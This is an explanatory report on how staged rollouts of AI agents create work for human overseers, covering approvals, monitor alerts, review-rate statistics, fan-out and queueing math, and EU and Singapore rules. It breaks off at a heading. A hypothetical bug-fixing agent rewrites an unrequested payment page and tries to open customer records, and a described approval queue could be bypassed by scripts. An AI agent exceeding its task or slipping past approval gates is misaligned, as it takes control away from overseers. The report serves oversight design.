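# Staged deployment of autonomous AI agents and the human oversight load it creates

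## What is staged deployment of AI agents, and what work does it give to people?

Staged deployment means releasing a system first to a few people or for a narrow purpose, then more widely if the early steps go well. Organisations now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines agents by their tools in much the same way, though Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. Under this definition, a model that can only draft replies to customers becomes an agent once it can also send them.

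A stage gate is a set of conditions, fixed in advance, for widening, halting or reversing a rollout between one step and the next. For example, a company might give a coding agent to twenty engineers for a month, then give it to another two hundred only if the agent's changes broke the live product no more often than the engineers' own changes did.

That example gate measures the agent's mistakes but not the time the twenty engineers spent keeping them down. This time is the oversight load, the working time that agents require from people for approvals, questions, alerts, corrections and review of finished work. An agent can pass every technical test and still give its supervisors more work than they can handle. A small first stage may hide this problem, because twenty attentive volunteers can handle a load that a whole company cannot. Whether staging lowers the risk of overwhelming supervisors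 or only postpones it depends a good deal on what the oversight work consists of.

### One bug, and the people it needs

Suppose an online shop sometimes applies a discount code twice, and a developer hands the bug to a coding agent.

The agent reads the code and proposes changing the function that adds up the basket. The developer may have to approve this plan. Misunderstandings are easiest to fix at this point because nothing has changed yet. Next the agent needs to run some tests and install a missing package. If the settings require it, each of these actions triggers an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. Halfway through, the agent finds that customers can combine two different codes. Nothing in the code shows whether the shop intends that, so the agent stops and asks. A little later the developer notices that the agent has started to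 rewrite the payment page, which nobody wanted, and interrupts it. Then a monitoring program raises an alert because the agent tried to open a file of customer records, and someone has to review what happened and decide whether the session may continue. Finally the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. A person still has to read the changed code, and perhaps try the checkout by hand, before the change reaches customers.

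The question and the alert are both escalations, cases that an agent or an automated reviewer (a model or classifier that judges an agent's actions in place of a person) passes to a person for a decision. The interruption, by contrast, depended on the developer already watching, because no escalation alerted them. Watching takes time even on days when there is nothing to correct.

Practitioners tend to sort these forms of oversight by when a person gets involved. Someone "in the loop" decides before the agent acts, while someone "on the loop" watches and can step in. In batch review, people check finished work after it has accumulated. In AI-assisted oversight, software screens the work first and people see what it flags.

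Anthropic has published the best breakdown so far of how often each of these comes up, for its coding agent Claude Code. It is based on samples of 500,000 interruptions by people and 500,000 completed turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
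| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Requests for approval make up only about a ninth of the stops. Most of the rest need someone who knows the project well enough to say which approach to take, what the request meant, or what the test printed. A company that budgets only for approvals therefore leaves out much of the work. The figures cover stops that Claude initiated, so they probably omit many of the prompts that the product imposes. Claude also categorized the stops, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying sessions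 to check its work. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but granted that some of those questions may have been unnecessary.

Alerts are a newer source of work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built for a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The monitor tracks the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then examines what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Because a person has to review each false alarm, the monitor's sensitivity partly determines the oversight load.

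### Five things a rollout can widen

A staged rollout of a text model mostly varies who may use it. With an agent there are five separate things to widen, and an organisation can move any of them while holding the others still. For the bug-fixing agent they might look like this:

| What widens | An early stage | A later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Ten volunteers from one team | Every developer in the company |
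| Task types | Small bugs that an existing test covers | New features, changes to the database |
| Permissions | Read the code and suggest a fix | Edit files that a backup can restore, then publish to customers |
| Unattended running time | A few minutes between check-ins | Overnight |
| Agents at once | One per developer | Dozens in parallel |

Each way of expanding a deployment affects human work differently. New users bring more cases, but they often supervise these themselves, since each developer looks after the agent they started. Giving each developer more agents adds cases without adding people to handle them. New task types mainly change how long each case takes. Letting agents run unattended for longer can reduce interruptions during the day, but it leaves a larger and less familiar set of changes to read the next morning.

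An agent's permissions determine when a person needs to check its work. If an agent can only read, a mistake mostly wastes time, unless it leaks private data. If it can make reversible changes, a person can check afterwards and undo the damage. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, need to be checked beforehand because a later check can't undo them. These seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on Claude, Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent irreversible. The share very likely varies with the kind of work, but at that rate, an agent that had to ask only before irreversible actions would stop eight times in a thousand actions. The sample counts single actions, so long coding jobs with many small file edits weigh heavily in it, and software engineering supplied almost half of the total. An agent that answers customers' letters would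 have a very different share of irreversible actions.

Singapore's government now includes several of these limits in its official advice. The digital ministry (MDDI) announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations to restrict agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require human approval. The framework lists four triggers for a checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user.

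### From canary releases to GPT-2 and iterative deployment

Software companies were releasing new versions gradually long before modern AI. In a canary release, they send a new version to a small share of their users, watch for crashes and complaints, and then either widen the release or withdraw it. Much of what they watch is machine data, such as error rates and response times.

OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs. The company built it in four sizes and released the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in February. The next two followed in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI held back the larger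 versions because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside institutions studied the model under special agreements. Findings from the smaller versions helped the company make decisions about the larger ones. They found people discussing misuse but very little actual misuse, though Solaiman and colleagues noted that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

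Later writers drew two cautions from this period. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release by the use of the time between stages for monitoring and research that reduce risk. That time can be cut short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later. Staging is useful only while the developer can still withhold the model. The second caution, from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), is that a staged release may not reveal all the possible uses, and one remedy would be to let a neutral third party choose the early users.

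OpenAI later moved to what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, learns from how people use it, improves the safeguards, and applies the lessons to the next system. In *Our approach to AI safety*, OpenAI justified this partly by saying that society needs time to adjust. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it goes further and treats deployment as an aid to safety, in contrast to the "outsized caution" it now sees in its handling of GPT-2. Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he argued that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that the new account shifted the burden of proof onto people who raise concerns.

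Other critics Nolan interviewed doubted the method itself. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully dealt with it. Trager's condition matters for agents because letting a coding agent run overnight instead of for ten minutes is not obviously a minor change, even though it may only require changing one setting.

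### What changed with agents

With GPT-2 the main question was what bad people might do with the text. Answering it took real effort, but the effort came in a block, between one release and the next, and it fell on OpenAI and its research partners. Nobody had to sit beside GPT-2 while it wrote a poem. (Companies that host text models do go on policing misuse, so the contrast is one of degree.)

Releasing an agent raises the question of misuse too, but it also adds work that recurs with every task. Much of this work falls to the customer's staff, who already have other jobs. OpenAI saw this internally in 2026, when it gave the long-running model described above to a limited group of employees. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added the monitor and other safeguards, and then restored limited access. The small first stage exposed these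 faults, but it also left users with sessions to inspect and alarms to judge.

The usual way to give people this kind of control is to make the agent pause before an important step, show a person what it proposes, and resume when that person makes an explicit decision. The main platforms have independently arrived at much the same arrangement. Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can ask the user for a yes or no, or hand control back so that a person can change the details of an action before it is carried out. LangChain, a widely used software toolkit, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

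Other companies that build agents doubt that people can do this for every action. In replies to a consultation by the US standards agency NIST, Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Perplexity and Anthropic warned of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many, mostly harmless, approval prompts. In usage data, Anthropic also found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. It suggested as one likely reason that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People seem to be less involved when the work is hardest to follow, although some may check the result later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

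When Anthropic published those figures in February 2026, Claude Code still required manual approval of each action by default. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that, on most subscription plans, an automated reviewer now lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones by default. This change is itself a step in a rollout, because the agent runs for longer without human intervention, even though its users and tools stay the same.

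### Why nobody knows the load in advance

The number of approvals, questions and alerts in the first stage determines how many agents an organisation's reviewers can supervise, but tests before launch give a poor estimate of it. They use chosen tasks, usually with clear instructions, while real requests are often vague; 13 per cent of Claude Code's stops in the table above were attempts to find out what the user meant. Failures matter as much as tasks, because a new kind of failure can lead the organisation to add a monitor, which produces alerts that nobody had planned for.

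The users also change. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic says this may be one reason its longest unattended runs became shorter over the same period. An oversight load measured on January's users might not have been accurate for February's.

IMDA, the Singaporean authority that wrote the framework for agents, recommends gradual rollout with continuous monitoring because agents interact with a changing environment and nobody can anticipate all the risks upfront. The advice is sensible but hard to plan for, because someone has to choose the size of the first stage, set the conditions for moving past it and find reviewers before the agent has produced any real cases.

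## How is a rollout designed before its oversight load is known?

The size of the first stage, the number of reviewers and the stage gate all depend on an estimate of the oversight load. To make the estimate, the planner multiplies how often each form of oversight comes up in a task by the minutes it takes a person each time, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the number of tasks per day.

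Suppose twenty developers each give the bug-fixing agent five tasks a day, and an early trial suggests these figures:

| Form of oversight | Times per task | Minutes each | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Questions from the agent | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Corrections midway | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Review of finished work | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Alerts, which go to the security team | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |

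Each developer then spends 18 minutes per task, or an hour and a half a day, and the security team spends 100 minutes a day on alerts. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate which part of the load changes when a rollout expands in only one direction.

| What widens | What changes in the sum | Each developer's day |
|---|---|---|
| Users: 20 developers become 220 | Tasks and developers grow together | Still 1.5 hours |
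| Agents at once: one per developer becomes three | Tasks triple, with nobody added | 4.5 hours |
| Task types: new features as well as bugs | Final review takes 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| Permissions: the agent may publish to customers | Each task needs a careful five-minute approval | 1.9 hours |
| Unattended running time: overnight | Prompts, questions and corrections vanish, but final review takes 24 minutes | 2 hours |

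The first row looks harmless but is the easiest to get wrong. The security team now has to handle alerts from 1,100 tasks, which is more than 18 hours of work a day, with no added staff, even though the pilot seems to scale.

### Estimating the load from past cases and trial runs

Before launch, an organisation can give the agent last quarter's cases and have reviewers record how long they take to check the results. It can also run the agent in shadow mode, in which the agent works on live cases but its actions don't take effect, and staff do the work as usual.

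Both methods suit reviewing finished work, because the agent's output is the same whoever checks it afterwards. The planner can store the outputs once and test many review rules on them. The methods are harder to apply to questions, approvals and corrections, because a person's answer changes what the agent does next. If the developer at the online shop had said that customers may combine discount codes, the rest of the run would have gone differently, and the planner cannot tell how from a stored run. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction and say that when people intervene midway, the organisation has to run or simulate the agent with the oversight rule in force.

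Alerts need a different calculation, based on the false positive rate of the automated reviewer that watches an agent's actions. This rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly flags or blocks. Jarmak (August 2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a guide for engineers, that the rate does not define a workable policy until someone converts it into an expected number of cases for humans to handle. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless actions would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

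The rarity of dangerous actions matters as much as the reviewer's false-alarm rate. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. The automated reviewer catches all ten and passes 99% of the harmless actions, but flags the other 1%, about 1,000 a day. At five minutes each, the alerts take 84 hours a day to clear, and only about one in a hundred is real. Neither figure can be worked out from the 99% pass rate alone.

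### Scale AI's READY framework

READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), published by Chatrath et al. in September 2026, is a fairly complete method for the review of finished work. It calculates how much human review an agent needs to meet a given reliability target. Chatrath and most of her colleagues on the paper work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

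The organisation first writes a success test, a yes-or-no rule for deciding whether a case went well. The test can require more than a right answer, for example that the agent looked up the evidence it should have and followed the relevant policy.

The agent then works through a set of representative cases and attaches some signal to each result, such as a stated confidence. A threshold on this signal decides what happens next. The organisation accepts results at or above the threshold without review and escalates those below it to a reviewer. If *c* is the share of cases accepted, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of agent and reviewers together is

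R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

The cost of a case is the cost of running the agent, plus the cost of a review if the case is escalated. READY searches for the cheapest rule that meets the target. If every review costs the same, that rule is the one that sends the fewest cases to people.

A threshold tuned on one set of cases will perform better on those cases than on new ones. The organisation therefore freezes the rule and checks it on held-out cases. The rule qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability exceeds the target. If it fails, the organisation must test any adjusted threshold on new cases.

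Chatrath and colleagues tried this on clinical audits, with 16 agent systems and 750 cases. In each case, the agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes, no, or one of two versions of "cannot tell", and stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the thresholds and the other half to check them.

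Working alone on the development half, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of the held-out cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. When one case it got right was paired with one it got wrong, its confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance.

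At 1,000 cases a day and an illustrative six minutes per review, GPT-5.4 needs 39.2 reviewer hours a day and Sonnet 5 needs 29.6. If a reviewer can do six hours of this work a day, GPT-5.4 needs seven reviewers and Sonnet 5 needs five. Ranking the models by accuracy would have put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead.

The comparison probably understates the difference, because Sonnet 5 with its reviewers was more reliable, reaching an estimated 85.6% on the held-out cases against 82.8% for GPT-5.4 with its reviewers. Both overshot the target, partly because Chatrath and colleagues had added a five-point safety margin when choosing thresholds. The lowest review rate that reached 80% on the held-out cases was 29.3% for GPT-5.4 and 12.0% for Sonnet 5. These settings are fair for comparing the systems, but nobody could have picked them in advance because finding them required the held-out results.

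At 85.6% reliability, a qualified system still leaves about 144 errors in 1,000 audits a day. About 30 are in cases that a reviewer saw, and about 115 are in accepted cases that no person looked at. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can raise the target, but the share of cases needing review rises steeply. At a target of 85%, each of the 16 systems had to send more than 90% of its cases to review.

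Some systems were hard to supervise selectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the requirement. GLM-5.2, by contrast, needed review for only 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability of 76.2% was slightly above the target, but it failed because the lower bound was 72.5%.

Chatrath and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that sent every "cannot tell" verdict to a person, whatever its confidence. It did about as well as the confidence threshold alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Averaged over all systems and targets, it needed review for 48.9% of cases, against 53.0% for the threshold alone. The "cannot tell" verdicts were wrong more often. An organisation without a good confidence signal could reasonably start with a rule like this, but it would have to notice if those verdicts later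 became more reliable.

### What READY assumes about reviewers and cases

The weakest number in the study is the reviewers' 90% success rate, which Chatrath and colleagues say they assumed. Nobody reviewed the escalated cases. If reviewers succeeded only 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 would need review for 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 41.6%, or 68.8 and 41.6 hours a day in the example. Nine of the 16 systems would then qualify only by sending every case to a person.

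READY treats the reviewers' success rate, *h*, as a constant, but it may depend on how much they have to review. If people check less carefully when they have more to check, *h* falls, the formula requires more review, and the extra review may lower *h* further. Escalated cases may also be harder than average, as Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge, so a success rate measured on ordinary cases could overstate how well reviewers handle escalated ones.

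However, the study does give a break-even point for each frozen rule, which is the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still qualifies. It is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An organisation can measure its own reviewers' success rate and compare it with these figures. The lower a system's break-even point, the more reviewer performance can drop before the system no longer qualifies.

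The success test matters too. When Chatrath and colleagues also required that a run contain no disqualifying fault in the way the agent reached its answer, the average review share across systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 the shares became 46.9% and 41.6%, so the gap between them roughly halved. (The paper's text describes the pair as undeployable under this test, but its own results table has both qualifying.)

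The held-out half was drawn at random from the same pool as the development half, so the check guards against a threshold that fit the development half by chance, but not against a change in the work. A hospital with different patients, or the same hospital after a new model version, would need a new check. Chatrath and colleagues limit their claims accordingly and leave the monitoring of live systems to others. They also tested only the review of finished work. For a coding agent, this leaves out the prompts, questions and corrections, which take a third of each developer's time in the made-up example above.

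### Choosing the first stage and setting a capacity budget

The first live stage has to measure those interactions because stored runs cannot, so it should use the people who will do the job later, under their ordinary deadlines. Jarmak points out that a record from one reviewer reflects that reviewer as much as the agent, and that a record from one model version or set of prompts describes only that configuration.

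She also advises widening the agent's authority for one class of action at a time. Hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that the agent can safely change passwords across a network, where a mistake might lock everyone out. If the first stage mixes the two, the average result won't accurately describe either kind of action.

Reviewer capacity, the number of cases that reviewers can handle properly in a given time, sets the size of the stage. Five reviewers who each spend four hours a day on reviews can do 200 six-minute reviews a day. If the agents escalate 30% of their cases, the reviewers can cover about 670 cases a day. If the agents escalate 40% and a review takes nine minutes, the same reviewers can cover only about 330. A planner who does not know which is true should start somewhat below 330, because cases arrive unevenly.

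Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make this limit an explicit control in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They wrote the report at Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, for Australia's industry department, which has not adopted it as policy. They recommend that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. While the agents run, the organisation tracks how long requests wait, how many approvals a reviewer gives per hour, how long each one takes, and how often reviewers escalate or overrule. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

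This rule is appealing because it makes the agents' output depend on the reviewers' capacity. Without it, people who are overloaded will likely just approve faster, and the queue will look healthy. Pausing agents does mean giving up the work they were meant to do, which managers will feel at once. The rule seems much easier to agree on before the rollout than during a busy week.

Reid and colleagues suggest planting errors to find out when a reviewer is past the maximum load, though they do not say what that maximum should be. The organisation adds outputs it knows are bad, or replays of past near misses, to the stream of approvals and counts how many the reviewers catch. If the right decision in a past case is unclear, someone first judges it with plenty of time. The difference between that verdict and what reviewers decide under a normal load indicates what the oversight is missing.

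Planted errors take up reviewer time, and small tests give imprecise estimates of the catch rate. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and nearly 100%. Catching 90 out of 100 narrows the range to between 82% and 95%, but reviewing 100 planted errors at six minutes each takes ten hours. The catch rate is also not quite the same as *h* in READY's formula, because reviewers can spoil work that was right. To measure *h*, an organisation has to plant some correct cases too and check whether reviewers spoil them.

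### Gates for widening, halting and reversing

Many teams would widen an agent's authority once its approval rate reaches a set level. Jarmak traces one popular figure, about 95% of proposals approved without changes, to a practitioner's article and finds no measurement behind it. She would have the team first decide how large a rise in failures would make wider authority unacceptable, then collect enough cases to detect a rise of that size.

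Approval rates can also mislead. A reviewer may approve every database query, but only after correcting which customer's data it touches. Leaving rejected and expired proposals out of the count makes the agent look better than it is. If unmodified approvals and rollbacks are rising together, the rise in approvals may only mean that reviewers are working faster. Jarmak therefore keeps approvals, changes and later outcomes separate, and links a failure found weeks later to the approval of the action that caused it.

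A gate might look like this for the hospital that runs Sonnet 5 on 1,000 audits a day with a budget of 40 reviewer hours. All the thresholds except the break-even point are examples.

| Measure | Widen if | Halt if | Reverse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours a day | The projected load of the next stage fits the budget | The load exceeds 40 hours two days running | It stays above 40 hours for two weeks |
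| Reviewed cases that end up right | At least 85%, from enough test cases | Below 80% | Below 68%, the break-even point |
| Serious failures | None, over enough cases to matter | One that nobody can explain | The same failure again |

The gate for widening is based on the projected load of the next stage, since the present load only shows that reviewers can handle the current one. The gate also needs to define "halt", which can mean stopping one action, one session or every agent. Jarmak notes that if an agent carries on while a person decides, the refusal may come too late. The people named in the gate need the power to enforce it, so Reid and colleagues would let reviewers stop an agent, withdraw its tools and roll back its work.

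An approval gate may also fail to work as designed. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold her own agents' riskier actions until a person approved them. An audit found that the queue could be bypassed because some scripts went ahead when a required component was missing. She recommends sending a real rejection through the system to check whether it stops the action.

The hardest condition in the table is the last one, "enough cases to matter". Suppose the first stage completes 300 tasks without a serious failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean tasks gives approximately the same bound. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tasks are too few to establish that. At 10,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would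 mean 100 serious failures a day.

Those failures would create work as well as harm. If each takes a person five hours to fix, 100 of them add 500 hours a day, compared with 296 hours for routine review of 10,000 audits at Sonnet 5's rate. A clean first stage can therefore give a decent estimate of routine load, because routine reviews happen all the time, but still miss a larger load from rare failures. To lower the bound to one failure a day at that volume, the organisation would need 30,000 clean tasks, which would take 300 days at 100 tasks a day. Even then, the calculation assumes that tasks fail independently and that later tasks resemble the early ones.

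Jarmak accepts that where failures are rare and severe, a rollout may never gather enough cases to justify giving an action wider autonomy, even if its record is clean. She keeps a set of actions that always need a person's approval. The capacity budget must therefore cover some oversight load that persists even as trust grows, and that load increases with the number of agents.

### What the EU and Singapore require

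None of the official texts gives a figure for the oversight load. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them and staying aware of the temptation to over-rely on them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets the organisations decide how to arrange their own resources for this. The only headcount in these articles is for remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

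These duties do not yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI inside regulated products. An agent that fixes discount codes would probably fall under neither.

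Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI deals more directly with the practical problems of oversight. It recommends gradual rollout and the approval checkpoints described earlier. It also warns that overseers may tire of alerts or trust the system too much, and advises organisations to train them and audit whether their oversight works. Neither the framework nor the EU Act sets a ratio of reviewers to agents or limits the number of cases per person, so a company could follow both and still give one trained, authorised reviewer a thousand approvals a day.

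## How many agents can a team of reviewers supervise?

A capacity budget counts cases per day, but agents need help at particular moments, and a reviewer can deal with only one case at a time. A team with enough hours in the day can still leave agents waiting. The starting point is the planner's sum for a day's oversight load, worked out for an average hour instead:

load = number of agents × requests per agent per hour × handling time per request.

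A request here is anything that needs a reviewer's attention while the agent works, such as an approval prompt, a question or an alert. Suppose twenty agents each make one request every two hours, and each takes a reviewer four minutes. The load is 20 × 0.5 × 4 = 40 minutes of work an hour. Utilisation is this load divided by the reviewers' available working time. One reviewer who does nothing else has 60 minutes an hour, so utilisation is 67%. With 30 agents it reaches 100%.

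However, most people who supervise agents also have other work. A developer who can spend a quarter of the day on supervision has 15 minutes an hour for it, and between seven and eight agents would take up 100% of that time.

### Fan-out, the estimate from robotics

Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they wanted one person to run several search-and-rescue robots. They called the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If a robot works alone for a time NT and then needs a person for a time IT, then

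fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

An agent that works for 116 minutes and then needs four minutes of help has a fan-out of 120 / 4 = 30. This matches the earlier figure because fan-out is the number of agents that brings one person's utilisation to 100%.

Neglect time proved hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) first put simulated robots at random places in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before they arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too high. People running the robots redirected them early when they saw one heading for a dead end, and set short goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, the time from one command until the robot stops or gets another command, and divided that by interaction time (IT). A company that times how long a coding agent can run in tests may overestimate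 neglect time in the same way, since a developer who doesn't trust the agent will interrupt it much sooner.

In the main experiment, eight people with 18 robots each raced to find ten targets in a maze for prize money. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and each person kept only 1.5 of them moving on average. When the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles, that number was 5.1. With these planning robots, it rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles and was 4.0 on a smaller screen that forced people to scroll. Since the number varied this much for the same kind of robot, a ratio of agents to reviewers is probably also hard to carry over from one kind of work to another.

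Olsen and Wood also suspected that IT grows with the number of robots, because the person has to work out which robot needs attention and then remember what it was doing. Their data loosely fit this. The effect could be large for software agents. If recalling the agent's task added two minutes to each request in the example, handling time would rise to six minutes and the fan-out would fall from 30 to 20.

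*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, uses the measured help that one robot needed to estimate that ten such robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive together or how long a robot may wait for help.

### The correction for waiting time

The original formula assumes that the person notices every problem immediately and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption and added a waiting time, WT:

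fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

In one experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one busier than the other. Drones in trouble waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Accounting for both kinds of delay cut the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise in the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the operator's support software.

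The 36% cut came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons on its own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against applying them to other fields.

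Still, the long delays before problems were noticed suggest that the load formula is incomplete. It counts requests, so it misses agents that go wrong without making one. A developer supervising thirty agents would probably have been looking at something else when the bug-fixing agent began to rewrite the payment page.

The correction can also be too strict for software. It counts each minute a drone waits as a minute of the operator's work, which makes sense if the drone is flying into danger, but many software agents can wait safely. In the office example, an eight-minute wait would cut the corrected fan-out to about 11, even though a reviewer with 20 agents is busy only two-thirds of the time. For agents that can wait safely, it seems better to calculate the wait separately and then decide whether it is acceptable.

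### One reviewer and a queue

A simple queueing model gives the wait. It assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are quick and a few take much longer. With a mean of four minutes, about 8% of requests take more than ten. The reviewer takes requests in order, and agents go on making new ones at the same rate while earlier ones wait. For one reviewer, the mean wait before a request gets attention is then

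mean wait = handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation).

With 20 agents, utilisation is 67% and the mean wait is 4 × 0.667 / 0.333, or 8 minutes. With 28 agents, utilisation is 93% and the mean wait is 56 minutes. At 30 agents, the queue grows without limit. Going from 20 agents to 28 adds 40% to the work but makes the wait seven times as long, because random requests sometimes arrive in clusters and the reviewer needs idle time to catch up. At 93% utilisation, the reviewer has only four idle minutes an hour.

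Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly when utilisation exceeded 70%, which is another reason to stay well below 100%. A reviewer with 28 agents may therefore also be making worse decisions.

The waits depend on how much handling times vary. If every request took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long. If the standard deviation of handling times were twice the mean, the average wait with 20 agents would be 20 minutes instead of 8.

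The assumption that agents keep asking while they wait matters even more. Many agents stop work until they get an answer, and a stopped agent can't ask anything else, so the queue no longer grows without limit. Thirty agents of this kind, each making a request every two hours while it is working, would wait about 14 minutes on average, with four of them stopped at any moment. With 60 agents, about half would be stopped at any time, so doubling the number of agents would get little more done. Olsen and Wood describe this as a plateau, where past a certain number of robots the operator's attention is fully occupied and further robots add nothing.

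### Why sharing reviewers shortens the wait

If the rollout reaches 200 agents and eight reviewers share one queue, the agents create 400 minutes of review work an hour. The reviewers have 480 minutes available, so utilisation is 83%. Under the original assumptions, the mean wait is about 1.6 minutes.

The reviewers are busier than the lone reviewer with 20 agents, yet the agents wait only a fifth as long, because any free reviewer can take the next request, so nobody sits idle while a colleague's queue grows. If the company instead gave each reviewer 25 agents of their own, utilisation would still be 83%, but the mean wait would be 20 minutes.

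A small pilot can therefore overstate how many reviewers are needed in normal operation. A planner who copied the pilot's ratio of one reviewer to 20 agents would hire ten reviewers for 200 agents, although eight would give much shorter waits than the pilot did.

The saving depends on the reviewers being interchangeable. In practice, people who share a pool often divide it up. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search simulated buildings and grounds for explosives with up to 14 robots, either alone or in pairs. One partner commonly concentrated on mines outdoors and the other on bombs indoors, and the pairs that divided the mine-clearing robots most unevenly found more mines. Specialising can work well, but it moves a company some way from one queue of eight towards several smaller ones.

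### What happens when many agents ask at once

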